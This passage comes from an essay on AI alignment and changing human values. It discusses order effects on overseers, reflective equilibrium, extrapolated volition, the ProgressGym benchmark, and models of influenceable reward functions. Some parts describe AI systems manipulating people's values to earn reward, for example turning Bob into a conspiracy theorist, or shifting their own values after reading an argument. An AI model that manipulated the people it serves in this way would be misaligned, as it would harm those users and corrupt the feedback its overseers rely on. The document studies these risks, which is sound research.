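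Order effects matter in amplification because the Overseer sees the answer to one sub-question before choosing the next. If a new assistant raises the closest comparison first and the old one raised it last, the verdict may change even though the Overseer's values have not. In the trolley experiment, responses differed by up to 24 percentage points between the two orders. Repeating the question in the same order would not reveal the problem, because every answer would have the same bias. A debater who spoke first could exploit the effect by opening with the example that makes the next one look worst.

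As far as anyone has been able to measure, hiring philosophers as overseers would not remove this dependence. It would change the answers somewhat, because philosophers rated Push and Switch as slightly less bad than other academics did and chose the gamble a little less often. A company that replaced members of the public with ethicists halfway through a project could therefore think that people's values had changed when only its staff had.

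Supplying more arguments might make people's answers steadier. If people mostly defend their first decision, as Stanley and colleagues found, their answers will be the same before and after they read the arguments. That should worry the designers, because the system will have few changes to copy, including few reasoned ones. Where the first decision depended on the order of the cases or the wording of the question, the arguments may help people justify it.

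Designers also need to keep the amount of reflection constant if they want to compare one round with the next. Suppose they collect quick judgements about Drop and Switch in the first year, then try to improve quality in the second by adding a waiting period and asking people to consider both sides. In the trolley experiment, a change of this kind reduced the share of people who rated the two cases the same by 15 percentage points. Anyone comparing the two years would see a substantial shift in moral opinion, and a model trained on the new answers would copy it, although the same people might have answered as before under the old instructions. To find out whether opinion had changed, the designers would have to put some of the second year's questions to a random group under the first year's conditions.

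## Would longer or idealised deliberation settle on one set of values?

The experiments on reflection lasted from 15 seconds to the length of a philosophy course. Someone who wants to build AI systems on considered human judgement can object that this is far too short. People's values might settle if people had years to think, knew all the facts and faced no pressure from others. No experiment can test this, so the evidence consists of philosophical arguments, thought experiments and one formal model.

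In amplification and debate, the harm an inherited change in values can do depends on whether longer deliberation settles on one set of values. Suppose one assistant starts from a weight of 0.60 on privacy and another from 0.75, and each round of reflection halves the difference between them. After five rounds they differ by less than 0.005, so it hardly matters which version of the Overseer the designers copied. Now suppose reflection pushes any weight below 0.70 down towards 0.50 and any weight above 0.70 up towards 0.90. The difference then grows from 0.15 towards 0.40. In that case, a small drift in values just before the designers collect their data could move the Overseer's weight across 0.70 and permanently change the values the system settles on.

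### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives the best-known account of how a person's values might settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It starts from considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also discards hesitant judgements. The person then looks for general principles that would account for the remaining judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, the person may revise either. The person reaches reflective equilibrium when the principles and judgements fit together.

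In a narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that match the judgements they began with and corrects a few inconsistencies. A wide one is much more demanding, because the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics, and can give up any of the original judgements. Michael DePaul stresses that someone might read Marx or Nietzsche and abandon most of their earlier beliefs. The method permits this, but it has no separate test for whether the argument that converted them was sound or only persuasive.

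Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, added a condition to stop people from using the same judgement twice. Suppose the Overseer in the airport example adopts the principle that nobody may scan a face without consent, because it fits her objection to the cameras. She then defends the principle with a theory of privacy, but her only reason for accepting the theory is that it condemns the cameras. The theory adds no support to the principle, but it would if she had accepted it because of her views on opening other people's letters.

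Rawls doubted that anyone could ever finish considering all the alternatives. He also conceded that a person may have no unique equilibrium, and that both the starting judgements and "the course of reflection itself" may affect the result. He left these questions aside and described the method as a kind of psychology that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. David Copp objects that people can change their minds while all the relevant facts stay the same, so the standard of justification changes too. D. W. Haslett objects that even at a single moment a person's principles and judgements might fit together in several ways. Defenders reply that a belief can become better justified by fitting with everything else a person thinks, even if a different set of beliefs would also have fitted together.

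Agreement between people is even harder to reach. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every individual is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even with numerous constraints on how the individuals deliberated, the community rarely converged on a small number of equilibria. The model cannot establish how real people would behave, but it undermines the assumption that a group will agree once each member has thought things through.

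### Three beliefs about rescue

A conflict between three common beliefs, based on an argument that Peter Singer published in 1972, shows how careful people can end up in different places:

- D: distance does not affect what we owe people.
- N: we must save a nearby drowning child if the cost to us is modest.
- L: we may spend money on luxuries while distant people die.

Assume that the price of a modest luxury would save the life of someone far away. If we must save the nearby child at that cost and distance makes no difference, we must also save the distant person, so L is false. Any two of the beliefs are consistent, but all three together are not.

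A person who considers the beliefs one at a time and rejects any that contradicts those she has already accepted will always reject the last one. Of the six possible orders, two lead to each of the three outcomes.

| Considered last | Beliefs she keeps | What she concludes |
|---|---|---|
| L | D and N | She must give up luxuries to save distant people |
| D | N and L | She owes more to people who are near her |
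| N | D and L | She may walk past the drowning child |

Each of these positions is consistent, so searching for contradictions would never give her a reason to abandon the one she holds. Her continuing to hold it therefore doesn't show that she is right, or that she would have reached the same position if her deliberation had gone differently.

Hardly anyone would accept the third position, because people are much surer that they must save the child than of the other two beliefs. Rawls's method can take this into account. Suppose a person's confidence is 0.95 in N, 0.75 in D and 0.70 in L, and she gives up whichever belief she is least sure of. If her confidence stays fixed, she will give up L, whatever order she considers the beliefs in. But people often become surer of a belief by dwelling on it and finding cases that support it. If she begins by thinking about luxuries and this raises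 her confidence in L by 0.10, it will be 0.80 when she notices the conflict, and she will give up D instead.

These numbers are invented, but the order of the cases had a sizeable effect on real judgements in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's trolley experiment. A defender of reflective equilibrium can answer that a well-informed person would know about such effects and compensate, for example by going through the cases again in the opposite order. This would show her that her verdict depends on the order, but she would still have to decide which verdict to keep.

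Longer deliberation can also add positions. She might replace N with the narrower belief that she must save a child when nobody else can. She could then keep D and L as well, since many people could help the distant strangers. An opponent would ask her to imagine ten bystanders at the pond, all doing nothing. Most people would say that she still has to wade in, which counts against the narrower belief. Argument can evidently eliminate a position that looked stable, and this is the best reason to hope that people who think for longer will end up with closer values. But deliberation also led her to that position in the first place, and nobody has shown that it must eliminate positions faster than it creates them.

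T. M. Scanlon suggests that two people who reach different results should go back through their reasoning, find the step where they diverged, and ask whether either would now take that step differently. This could resolve many disagreements. But if both are still content with their choices, Scanlon accepts that the two positions may be equally justified.

In this example, an Overseer could move from the second position to the first after a good argument about distance, then return a few years later after a good argument about special duties to people close by. She would endorse each change when she made it. A system that copied all her reasoned revisions and nothing else would make both changes too, so its answer about luxuries would depend on the year training stopped.

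### What a fully informed person would want

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium starts from a person's initial judgements. If those judgements aren't credible, he argued, making them consistent won't make them credible, and the result may be a coherent fiction. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed testing desires against facts. In his account, a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant information. For example, someone might want to be a surgeon only because her father admired surgeons. If the wish faded as she repeatedly pictured the working day, it would fail the test.

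Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) separates the person who has the information from the person who receives the benefit. In one example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed version would want the actual person to want, since the two can need different things. Someone who knows everything has no use for a map, but would still want his lost and ignorant self to look for one.

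Both are what philosophers call full-information accounts of value. They seem more likely than reflective equilibrium to produce a single answer, because there is only one complete set of facts. Critics mainly doubt that anyone could take in all those facts without becoming a different person depending on how they did it.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argues that we can know some lives only by living them. To compare life in a monastery with life as a touring musician, a fully informed version of a person would need to have experienced both. But whichever life came first would change what the second felt like. Wiping the person's memory after each life would keep the experiences separate, but to compare them the person would eventually have to recall them all together, and we have no reason to trust how someone would react to that. Sobel adds that the fully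 informed self might see the actual person as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and think the actual person's life not worth living.

Connie Rosati raised another difficulty in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). How well someone appreciates a life depends on their character, and the traits that let a person value solitude may prevent them from seeing the appeal of a crowded tour bus. No single character could fully appreciate every life. If idealisation changes the person's character to make this possible, the actual person may reasonably ask why the changed person's preferences should count as their own.

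These objections count mainly against requiring "full" information. Lonnie needs only one fact about dehydration, and the order in which he learns everything else makes no difference. The same is true of the airport Overseer who would accept face recognition if she saw an audit of its errors. Asking what she would think if she knew a little more is often sensible. The objections become serious when the extra information includes whole ways of life, as it would if an AI system tried to work out what people would want after centuries of moral development.

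### Extrapolating what humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an AI system that would predict what all humans would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had developed further together. The system would then act where those predicted wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and decides on box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B.

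The extrapolation is supposed to change people's values as well as their beliefs. In another example, Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes hatred never justifies killing. The system would predict that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it would not count killing Steve as something Fred wants. Yudkowsky wanted the system to discover which present practices later generations will regard as crimes, as people now regard slavery.

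He defined three measures of how an extrapolation can go wrong. Spread is unpredictability, as when small accidents would decide what Fred comes to want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

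Yudkowsky did not assume that people's values would converge, and he thought it quite unlikely that everyone would arrive at a single moral theory. He expected even one man, Fred, to produce different AI designs in different possible futures. Where humanity's future depends on choices people have not yet made, he wanted the system to leave the options open and wait. It would update its picture of what humanity wants as people made those choices, so the proposal does not call for a permanent snapshot.

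When spread and muddle are too great, the system should stop rather than guess. A young system would set the problem aside and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, so that the attempt would "fail visibly and safely". Yudkowsky also suggested that it should be easier for future selves to veto something than to require it, though he soon had doubts about building this into the starting design. For example, if there were an 80% chance that our distant successors would attach great value to cheesecake, for reasons we could not grasp, the system should perhaps prevent people from destroying cheesecake, but it should not make anyone fill their life with it.

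The safeguards work when the system can detect the disagreement. The rescue example is harder, because a system that always considers the beliefs in the same order would get the same answer every time. The spread would be close to zero, Fred would find the conclusion easy to understand, and nothing would trigger a shutdown. The designers would have to make the system vary the order and anything else about the process that they had chosen arbitrarily.

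Yudkowsky recognised a version of this problem. The programmers have to define the first method of extrapolation, and the system can then use it to work out which method people would prefer. Different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He accepted this as long as every one of them led to a world that was good to live in. That is a big condition for someone worried about values that people passed on by accident, because people would have to judge whether the world was good by values they already hold.

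A human check on the result has a related weakness. Yudkowsky considers appointing a person to look at the predicted outcome and give a single yes or no. He then asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to seeing their country in 2000. Even most opponents of slavery would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A reviewer might block real moral progress for the same reason, or approve something terrible because a long chain of arguments made it look like progress.

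*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* questions whether extrapolation uncovers something people already want. It contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a large random pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, will end. With a certain education, the hunter-gatherer might also come to care about this, but a different education would probably have led him to care about something else. It is hard to see what in the original man could make either education the right one.

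### A goal defined by an imagined thinker

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to state precisely a goal of the same general kind as Yudkowsky's. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to find out what to value instead of listing the values. Christiano's version bases the AI system's goal on what a hypothetical human would conclude after extremely long deliberation. He later explained that he was trying to write a definition so exact that it amounted to computer code, which would return the value of an outcome if run for a very long time. Nobody would actually run the code, so the AI system would have to reason about what it would return, much as a mathematician can prove things about a number too large to write down.

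Christiano claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a system pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

A definition of this kind specifies a starting person and a process and takes the result as the goal, so any change in the imagined thinker's values along the way becomes part of the goal. Learning something important in the first century would improve the goal, but if boredom or isolation distorts the thinker's values in the second, the goal includes the distortion unless the thinker notices and corrects it. One advocate of a similar approach wrote that deliberation should go on until we expect it to have converged adequately. This assumes that there is something to converge on and that we could recognise it.

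A critic of indirect normativity listed several ways the process could fail, such as social pressures going wrong among the simulated people, or the ideal environment twisting them in ways nobody can foresee. The critic argued that because we can already describe these failures from outside, we cannot treat the result as the definition of human values. Another participant feared that the AI system might influence the imagined thinker, because a thinker who wonders what the system will do with the answer could end up choosing a goal that suits the system. The reply was that the system has no such power if the thinker ignores it, although a thinker who ignores it also knows less about the consequences of the choice.

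Christiano later raised two concerns of his own. He was not sure that an AI system capable of acquiring power would be able to reason about such an abstract definition. He was also uneasy about relying on decisions by hypothetical people very unlike real ones, though he considered this the lesser concern. Sobel's and Rosati's arguments suggest that it deserves more weight, at least for questions of value, because the difference between a hypothetical thinker and any real person casts doubt on the thinker's authority.

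### Reflection, instinct and sheltered people

Wei Dai suggested a way to use idealised people without simulating them at the start. They would be detailed computer copies of people, living together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment where nobody could manipulate them. The AI system's ultimate goal would refer to the group's reflective equilibrium. Because working out that equilibrium would take too much computing power, the system would begin by learning from actual people, as the best available guide to what the idealised ones would say. If these people's values became corrupted, the system might later become powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out the answer from its ultimate goal.

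Wei Dai counted moral and philosophical reflection among the safety mechanisms that humans already have. Vladimir Slepnev disagreed, arguing that reflection diverges and is unsafe, and that low-level instincts keep it in check. For example, a person's grand theory of society might imply that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, but a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong stops them.

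In reply, Wei Dai said that our instincts come from a narrow range of situations and that we can't trust them outside it. He asked Slepnev to imagine a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures evolve by accident. May the player shut it down? Does it matter if she saves the game first but never intends to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Never shutting it down is risky too, because if the creatures have no moral importance, keeping them running could waste resources that might have done a lot of good.

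Another participant based an answer on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's objection to irreversibly destroying unique knowledge and experience. Wei Dai responded by imagining a creature that suffers terribly, with no end in sight, and a second creature that can read its thoughts. On this principle, the second creature should keep the first going because its thoughts are irreplaceable, and the suffering would count for nothing. Wei Dai said he was very unsure about all these questions. In this exchange, reflecting on an intuition exposed a flaw in a principle but did not supply a better one.

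Wei Dai later proposed that intuition and explicit reasoning should act as safety checks on each other. This covers more cases than either side's original position, because people can use reasoning to catch instincts that go wrong in new situations, and instinct to catch theories that lead to mass murder. It works less well when the two disagree and neither is clearly wrong. For example, many people feel that buying a luxury is fine but also find the argument against it convincing. They can then see that there is a conflict, but not which side is mistaken.

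Rohin Shah doubted that sheltered people could judge situations they had never lived through. He cited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique, agreed to undergo it, and quickly changed his mind. Hitchens must already have known that it was very unpleasant, but the experience taught him something the description had not. Shah added that real circumstances would be as unfamiliar to the idealised people as strange new technology would be to us, so he would often trust the people who were there.

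Christiano answered that idealised people can choose to have any experience they think would improve their views. The environment is meant to let them decide what to experience and when, without the limits that technology or competition imposes on real people. Wei Dai similarly said that they would not have to face strange new inputs before they were ready. Shah conceded the point, having thought that the idealisation was meant to keep people away from experiences that might corrupt them.

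The concession resolves Shah's original objection, but some of the difficulty remains. Shah mentioned that an idealised person might decline to undergo waterboarding even if the experience was important for deciding what should happen to real people. Christiano acknowledged two ways the setting could distort people's judgement. Slepnev had pointed out that they might conclude they were in a simulation and act differently, and Wei Dai had pointed out that selfish people might look after their idealised selves instead of the real people they were supposed to speak for. Sobel's problem also returns, because idealised people who choose their experiences also choose the order. Someone who cares a lot about privacy may put off the year under constant surveillance until they have spent a decade reading arguments against surveillance, and the year will then feel different.

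Wei Dai's approach also depends on timing. He thought that any corruption of people's values before an AI system switched to the idealised group would probably never be undone, so he wanted researchers to start work on the idea early. Shah asked why a corrigible system and its overseer could not work it out together later, with better tools. Wei Dai answered that implementing the idea might be more of a technical task but could still involve hard philosophical problems, and that philosophy has no equivalent of experiments to show when an AI system is leading people astray.

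### Realist and anti-realist views of convergence

Even if everyone ended up with the same values, philosophers would disagree about what that meant. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, agreement among careful people who started from very different views could be evidence of the truth, just as agreement between separate measurements is evidence of a length. David Brink takes reflective equilibrium to provide this kind of evidence, and Daniels does so more tentatively. Disagreement would not refute realism, because some of the people might have reasoned badly. Stability would not prove anyone right either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone so firmly committed to killing at random that they could still hold that commitment at reflective equilibrium.

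Agreement between cultures is independent evidence for their values only if the cultures do not share a source of error. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines evolutionary debunking arguments, which claim that they do share one. According to these arguments, natural selection shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it was right. The paper borrows a thought experiment about a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that somebody gave her a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief might still be true, but she no longer has any reason to hold it. If natural selection produced our values in a similar way, people in every culture might converge because they have the same ancestors.

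Constructivists are anti-realists who think that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. In a simple version of this view, the correct values are those that people would reach through a suitable process of reflection, starting from their actual attitudes. Convergence would then settle what was right for everyone, rather than only being evidence of it. If people's reflections led to different values, there might be several correct answers, or no answer to which was best. Dale and Saad point out that this view is still partly open to debunking. Someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong might drop the belief after learning how it evolved, and a fully informed process of reflection would include that information.

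Realists and simple constructivists judge value drift differently. Suppose the airport Overseer gets used to face recognition, and her earlier and later selves would reach different conclusions even after unlimited reflection. A realist can say that the drift took her closer to the truth or further from it, though perhaps nobody can tell which. A simple constructivist has to say that each self would be right by its own standards. If both selves would reach the same conclusion, the constructivist can treat the drift as a detour on the way to the right answer, while the realist may still worry that both selves would be wrong.

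Debunking arguments also affect the instincts that Slepnev relied on, some more than others. Dale and Saad cite an argument by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer that evolution undermines self-interested values but not impartial benevolence. In the rescue example, this would count against the belief that we may buy luxuries, and in favour of ignoring distance. But evolution also plausibly explains why we feel so strongly about a child drowning in front of us. Someone who debunked that feeling too would lose the judgement that made the argument against luxuries persuasive. More ambitious versions target every moral belief and leave no values from which to start again. Dale and Saad stress that all of these arguments are controversial, and they do not claim that any of them succeeds.

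Dale and Saad are more concerned with how an AI system would respond to debunking arguments. A system trained without them might behave well until it read one in use and then change its values. Removing the arguments from the training data would probably not help with a very capable system, because their premises are scattered through texts on many subjects. The system might also notice the gap and infer that somebody had hidden the arguments because they would justify a change. Training it to accept every debunking argument would be no better, since some of them are bad. Dale and Saad tested none of this, but their reasoning suggests that a system's values can look settled only because it has not yet read an argument that would change them.

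Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) considers the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. This had been roughly his own best guess, but three problems bothered him. The first is circularity, because someone has to choose the idealisation, and it is hard to justify that choice without relying on the values the idealisation was supposed to supply. The second is indeterminacy, because different idealised versions of you might disagree. The third is passivity, because you can't spend your life trying to match a self you would supposedly become when you also have to decide who to be.

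Carlsmith concludes that the view can't provide the authoritative standard some people hope for unless we make strong assumptions about the facts, such as that nearly all reasonable idealisations agree. He still accepts that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give to the results of various processes or to the attitudes of various hypothetical people. A designer who chooses an idealised deliberator therefore still relies on present-day human judgement, because somebody has to decide whom to idealise, what they should learn first and when to stop, and will make those decisions with the values they hold at the time.

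## Can an overseer be kept up to date without copying every change?

Collecting new human judgements keeps an AI system up to date, but the system also learns any change in people's judgement, whatever caused it. The Overseer in the airport example, who said no to face recognition and then yes eighteen months later, can be used to test any design. A good design would adopt her yes if she had found a reason for it, discard it if the manufacturer's slanted briefing had produced it, and ask her again if she had only been tired. If she had just got used to the technology, someone should at least decide deliberately whether to follow her. A frozen snapshot fails this test because it keeps her no in all four cases, and full renewal fails because it copies her yes in all four.

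Several proposals fall between these extremes. Of those discussed here, only ProgressGym has experimental results, and its experiments used language models in place of people.

### Realigning a stand-in for people

Mai and colleagues propose a system with three parts. A human-level model stands in for people, a stronger model acts as planner, and a verifier uses fixed rules to check whether a finished solution is correct. Training goes through these steps:

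1. People train the human-level model on tasks that they can judge themselves.
2. The planner takes a task that is too hard for people and splits it into subtasks.
3. The human-level model solves each subtask and grades the result.
4. The planner assembles the pieces into a complete solution.
5. The verifier checks the complete solution.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the planner, using the verifier's score plus the sum of the grades as the reward.

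The cycle then restarts with people's latest judgements. Mai and colleagues expect changes in human values to "naturally propagate through the system" without anyone retraining all of it.

Their restaurant example shows how this can go wrong even when every piece is acceptable. An agent books a table at every restaurant the guests name before it looks for one that suits everybody. If six guests each name three restaurants, the agent could make up to 18 reservations for one dinner. The human-level model would approve the plan, because it grades the pieces separately and each does its job. A verifier that checks only whether the group has a table somewhere they all like would approve it too.

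Mai and colleagues call the assumption that good pieces lead to a good whole the part-to-complete generalization hypothesis. They suggest three ways to make it more likely to hold. Designers could restrict how the planner combines pieces, for example by banning loops inside loops, which would rule out the bad restaurant plan. They could keep subtasks about as hard as a person can check, so that less of the reasoning happens in the assembly step. Or they could have the human-level model judge a summary of the complete solution.

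The assembly step matters even more when values change. Suppose the task is to choose between two plans for station cameras. One subtask estimates the loss of privacy, another estimates the gain in safety, and the planner combines the two into a recommendation. If people's weight on privacy rises from 0.60 to 0.75, both estimates are as good as before, and the human-level model should give them the same grades. The recommendation could still reflect the old weight. The new weight would reach the recommendation if the planner made "How much should privacy count?" a subtask, or if the summary stated the weight. The verifier's rules could also reflect old values, and realigning the human-level model does not update them.

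No step in the procedure checks why people's values changed, so a change caused by a misleading briefing can get through as easily as one caused by a better argument. Mai and colleagues report no experiments, but they suggest testing the part-to-complete hypothesis on specialist tasks, with non-experts giving feedback on the pieces. To test the claim about changing values, researchers could change the instructions given to the people who train the human-level model and see whether the complete solutions change accordingly.

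### Learning from nine centuries of text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set the more ambitious goal of having algorithms learn from history how values develop. They worry that AI systems trained on today's judgements will entrench today's moral mistakes.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained two versions of the Llama 3 language model on that century's text, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of their time. To compare the models, they asked them 5,104 questions drawn from moral dilemmas and questionnaires about values and worldviews, and summarised the answers as 19 numbers.

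An AI system then moves through the centuries, learning from each stand-in's preferences. ProgressGym sets it three tasks:

- **Follow:** match the values of the current century.
- **Predict:** match the values of later centuries.
- **Coevolve:** influence the stand-ins as well as learn from them, so that they end up close to later centuries. The researchers simulate this influence by training the stand-ins on the AI system's output.

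The two kinds of algorithm tested were lifelong and extrapolative. A lifelong algorithm trains on the latest preferences in each century. An extrapolative algorithm forecasts preferences from past trends and trains on the forecast. One version extends the trend in a straight line to the next century, and another fits a curve and forecasts two centuries ahead. Each preference between a pair of answers is recorded as +1 or −1. If a preference has switched from −1 to +1, a straight line puts its next value at +3, so the algorithm gives it three times the weight of a preference that was +1 all along.

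Each algorithm either continued from the previous century's system or restarted from the original model. The researchers also compared two training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a model to predict people's preferences, then rewards answers that this model rates highly. DPO learns from the preferences directly.

| Algorithm | Starting point | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO |
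|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest preferences | Previous system | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Latest preferences | Original model | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Straight-line forecast | Previous system | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| Straight-line forecast | Original model | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Curved forecast | Previous system | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Curved forecast | Original model | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.5 | 29.8 |

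With DPO, the choice of algorithm made little difference. Systems that copied the latest preferences did slightly better than those that used forecasts, even at predicting later values. With RLHF, the curved forecast did best on both tasks when training started from the original model, but scores varied widely and some systems nearly failed. On the Coevolve task, copying the latest preferences scored 38.6 with RLHF, while both forecasting algorithms damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. With DPO on the same task, the curved forecast scored 39.0 and copying the latest preferences scored 36.7.

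Qiu and colleagues describe these results as "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". The main results do not include a comparison with a system that stays fixed, so they do not show how much following or forecasting helps. Forecasting would also be riskier with real people, because their answers are noisy. If the errors in different rounds are independent, a straight-line forecast one round ahead has about 2.2 times the error of a single round's answers. A quadratic curve fitted to three rounds and extended two rounds ahead has more than ten times the error.

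Historical text also probably can't show moral progress rather than just change. The Predict and Coevolve scores measure closeness to later centuries and give the latest ones the most weight, which amounts to treating whatever came later as better, although Qiu and colleagues say they made no assumption about the direction of progress. If writers in one century defended colonial rule more strongly than writers in the century before, a system that adopted their view early would gain points for it. Most people regard the abolition of slavery as progress because they have reasons to condemn slavery, and they would still have those reasons if the order had been reversed.

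The text is also an imperfect record of what people valued, because it includes only what some people wrote and others preserved, nearly all of it in English. Going by the published counts, one collection of legal documents supplies more than two thirds of the characters. If those documents come mostly from recent centuries, some of the apparent change in values is a change in the kind of text. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the lack of cultural diversity and say their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. The stand-ins also began as modern language models, so the 13th-century one probably retains much of what Llama 3 learned from modern writing.

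The books themselves could be more useful than the 19 numbers, because some of them contain the arguments people gave for changing their minds. Researchers could check whether opinion moved after an argument appeared and whether people still find that argument convincing. This would at least help distinguish reasoned changes in values from drift.

### Whose judgement should count?

Even with a perfect record of someone's values over time, designers would still have to decide which of those values to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later asks it to order fast food, so the assistant has to go against one of the two requests.

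Their formal model extends the Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts step by step to collect rewards. In the usual version, one reward function scores every action. In a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the person has a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate things. The state of the world s and the cognitive state θ both change in response to the AI system's action a, with probability

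T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same action can be good under one and bad under another. If no single way of acting is best under all the reward functions the person could come to have, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and designers have to choose whose judgement counts.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would score this at −100 now, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score it at +100. If Bob's values at the time determine each step's score, three steps total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over three or more steps, converting Bob therefore scores higher than leaving him alone.

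Most people would object to converting Bob, but the reason can't be found in the numbers, because a child who hates piano practice and later comes to love it could have exactly the same scores. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point, that a different story can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics. The model includes the change in θ, but not whether the person would approve of how it changed.

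Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts:

| Rule | Judgement that counts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's judgement at each moment | The AI system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's judgement at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person approves afterwards |
| Initial reward | The person's judgement at the start | The system holds people to old values |
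| Natural shifts | The judgements the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help people improve on those judgements |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current judgement, as long as the system does not alter how it develops | Little or nothing useful is left to do |
| Myopic reward | The current judgement, looking one step ahead | The system misses long-term harm |
| Privileged reward | One judgement that designers consider correct | Designers have to know which one that is |
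| ParetoUD | Every judgement the person could come to have | Often only inaction is acceptable |

Several existing methods resemble one of these rules. Systems that recommend videos or articles usually maximise clicks as they happen, which is close to real-time reward. RLHF for language models is close to final reward, because people compare answers after reading them, when they may already have been influenced. Debate is too, since the judge decides after the debaters have tried to persuade her. Training against a model of a human that designers never update is close to initial reward.

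Carroll and colleagues show that using only the initial judgement can still leave an incentive to influence people. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Regular retraining does not reliably fix this either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when designers collect his preferences, an assistant that serves those preferences will keep showing him conspiracy theories. When the designers ask again a year later, he'll say he wants more of them, so the new data will be up to date and will still confirm the old result.

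A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even though people later lose trust in it. Looking further ahead can correct this, but it also gives the system time to influence people slowly and benefit from doing so.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, tries to allow influence only when it is clearly welcome. A way of acting π qualifies if, compared with the system doing nothing (π₀), it leaves the person no worse off according to any cognitive state they could reach:

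EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged from θ. Among the options that qualify, the system then chooses one that it cannot improve for one state without making it worse for another.

In the station camera example, suppose the city already uses plan Y, and the judge might give privacy a weight of either 0.7 or 0.5. Deleting images within an hour improves Y at both weights, so the system may recommend it. Replacing Y with plan X is better at 0.7 but worse at 0.5, so the system must not recommend it, however good the judge's reasons for caring more about privacy. The rule also counts objections that the judge would have only after being manipulated. If a misleading briefing could convince the judge that deleting images early puts passengers in danger, the objection the judge would then have could block the early deletion too. In Bob's case, the rule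 permits only inaction, because his present self objects to any plan that shows him conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what is best for someone whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

### Giving earlier and later selves a share

Designers could also combine the different judgements instead of choosing one or requiring all of them to agree. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, develops this idea for people's own decisions. One of his examples is Aneri, who is choosing between conservation work and the police. She values self-direction slightly less than conformity, and police work would frustrate her as she is now. But she expects police training to make her value conformity more, which would leave her a little more content there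 than in conservation.

Pettigrew treats a person as a group whose members are their past, present and future selves. The person should evaluate an option a by calculating

V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) × Σᵢ αᵢ Uᵢ(s, a),

where P(s | a) is how likely the person now thinks outcome s is if they choose a, Uᵢ is how much self i values that outcome, and αᵢ is the weight given to that self. Only present beliefs count, while values come from all the selves. This separation would be useful in an AI system. When an audit shows that the airport's new equipment makes fewer mistakes, the system should use the new error rate at once and need not average it with the old one. It can be more cautious about a new weight on privacy.

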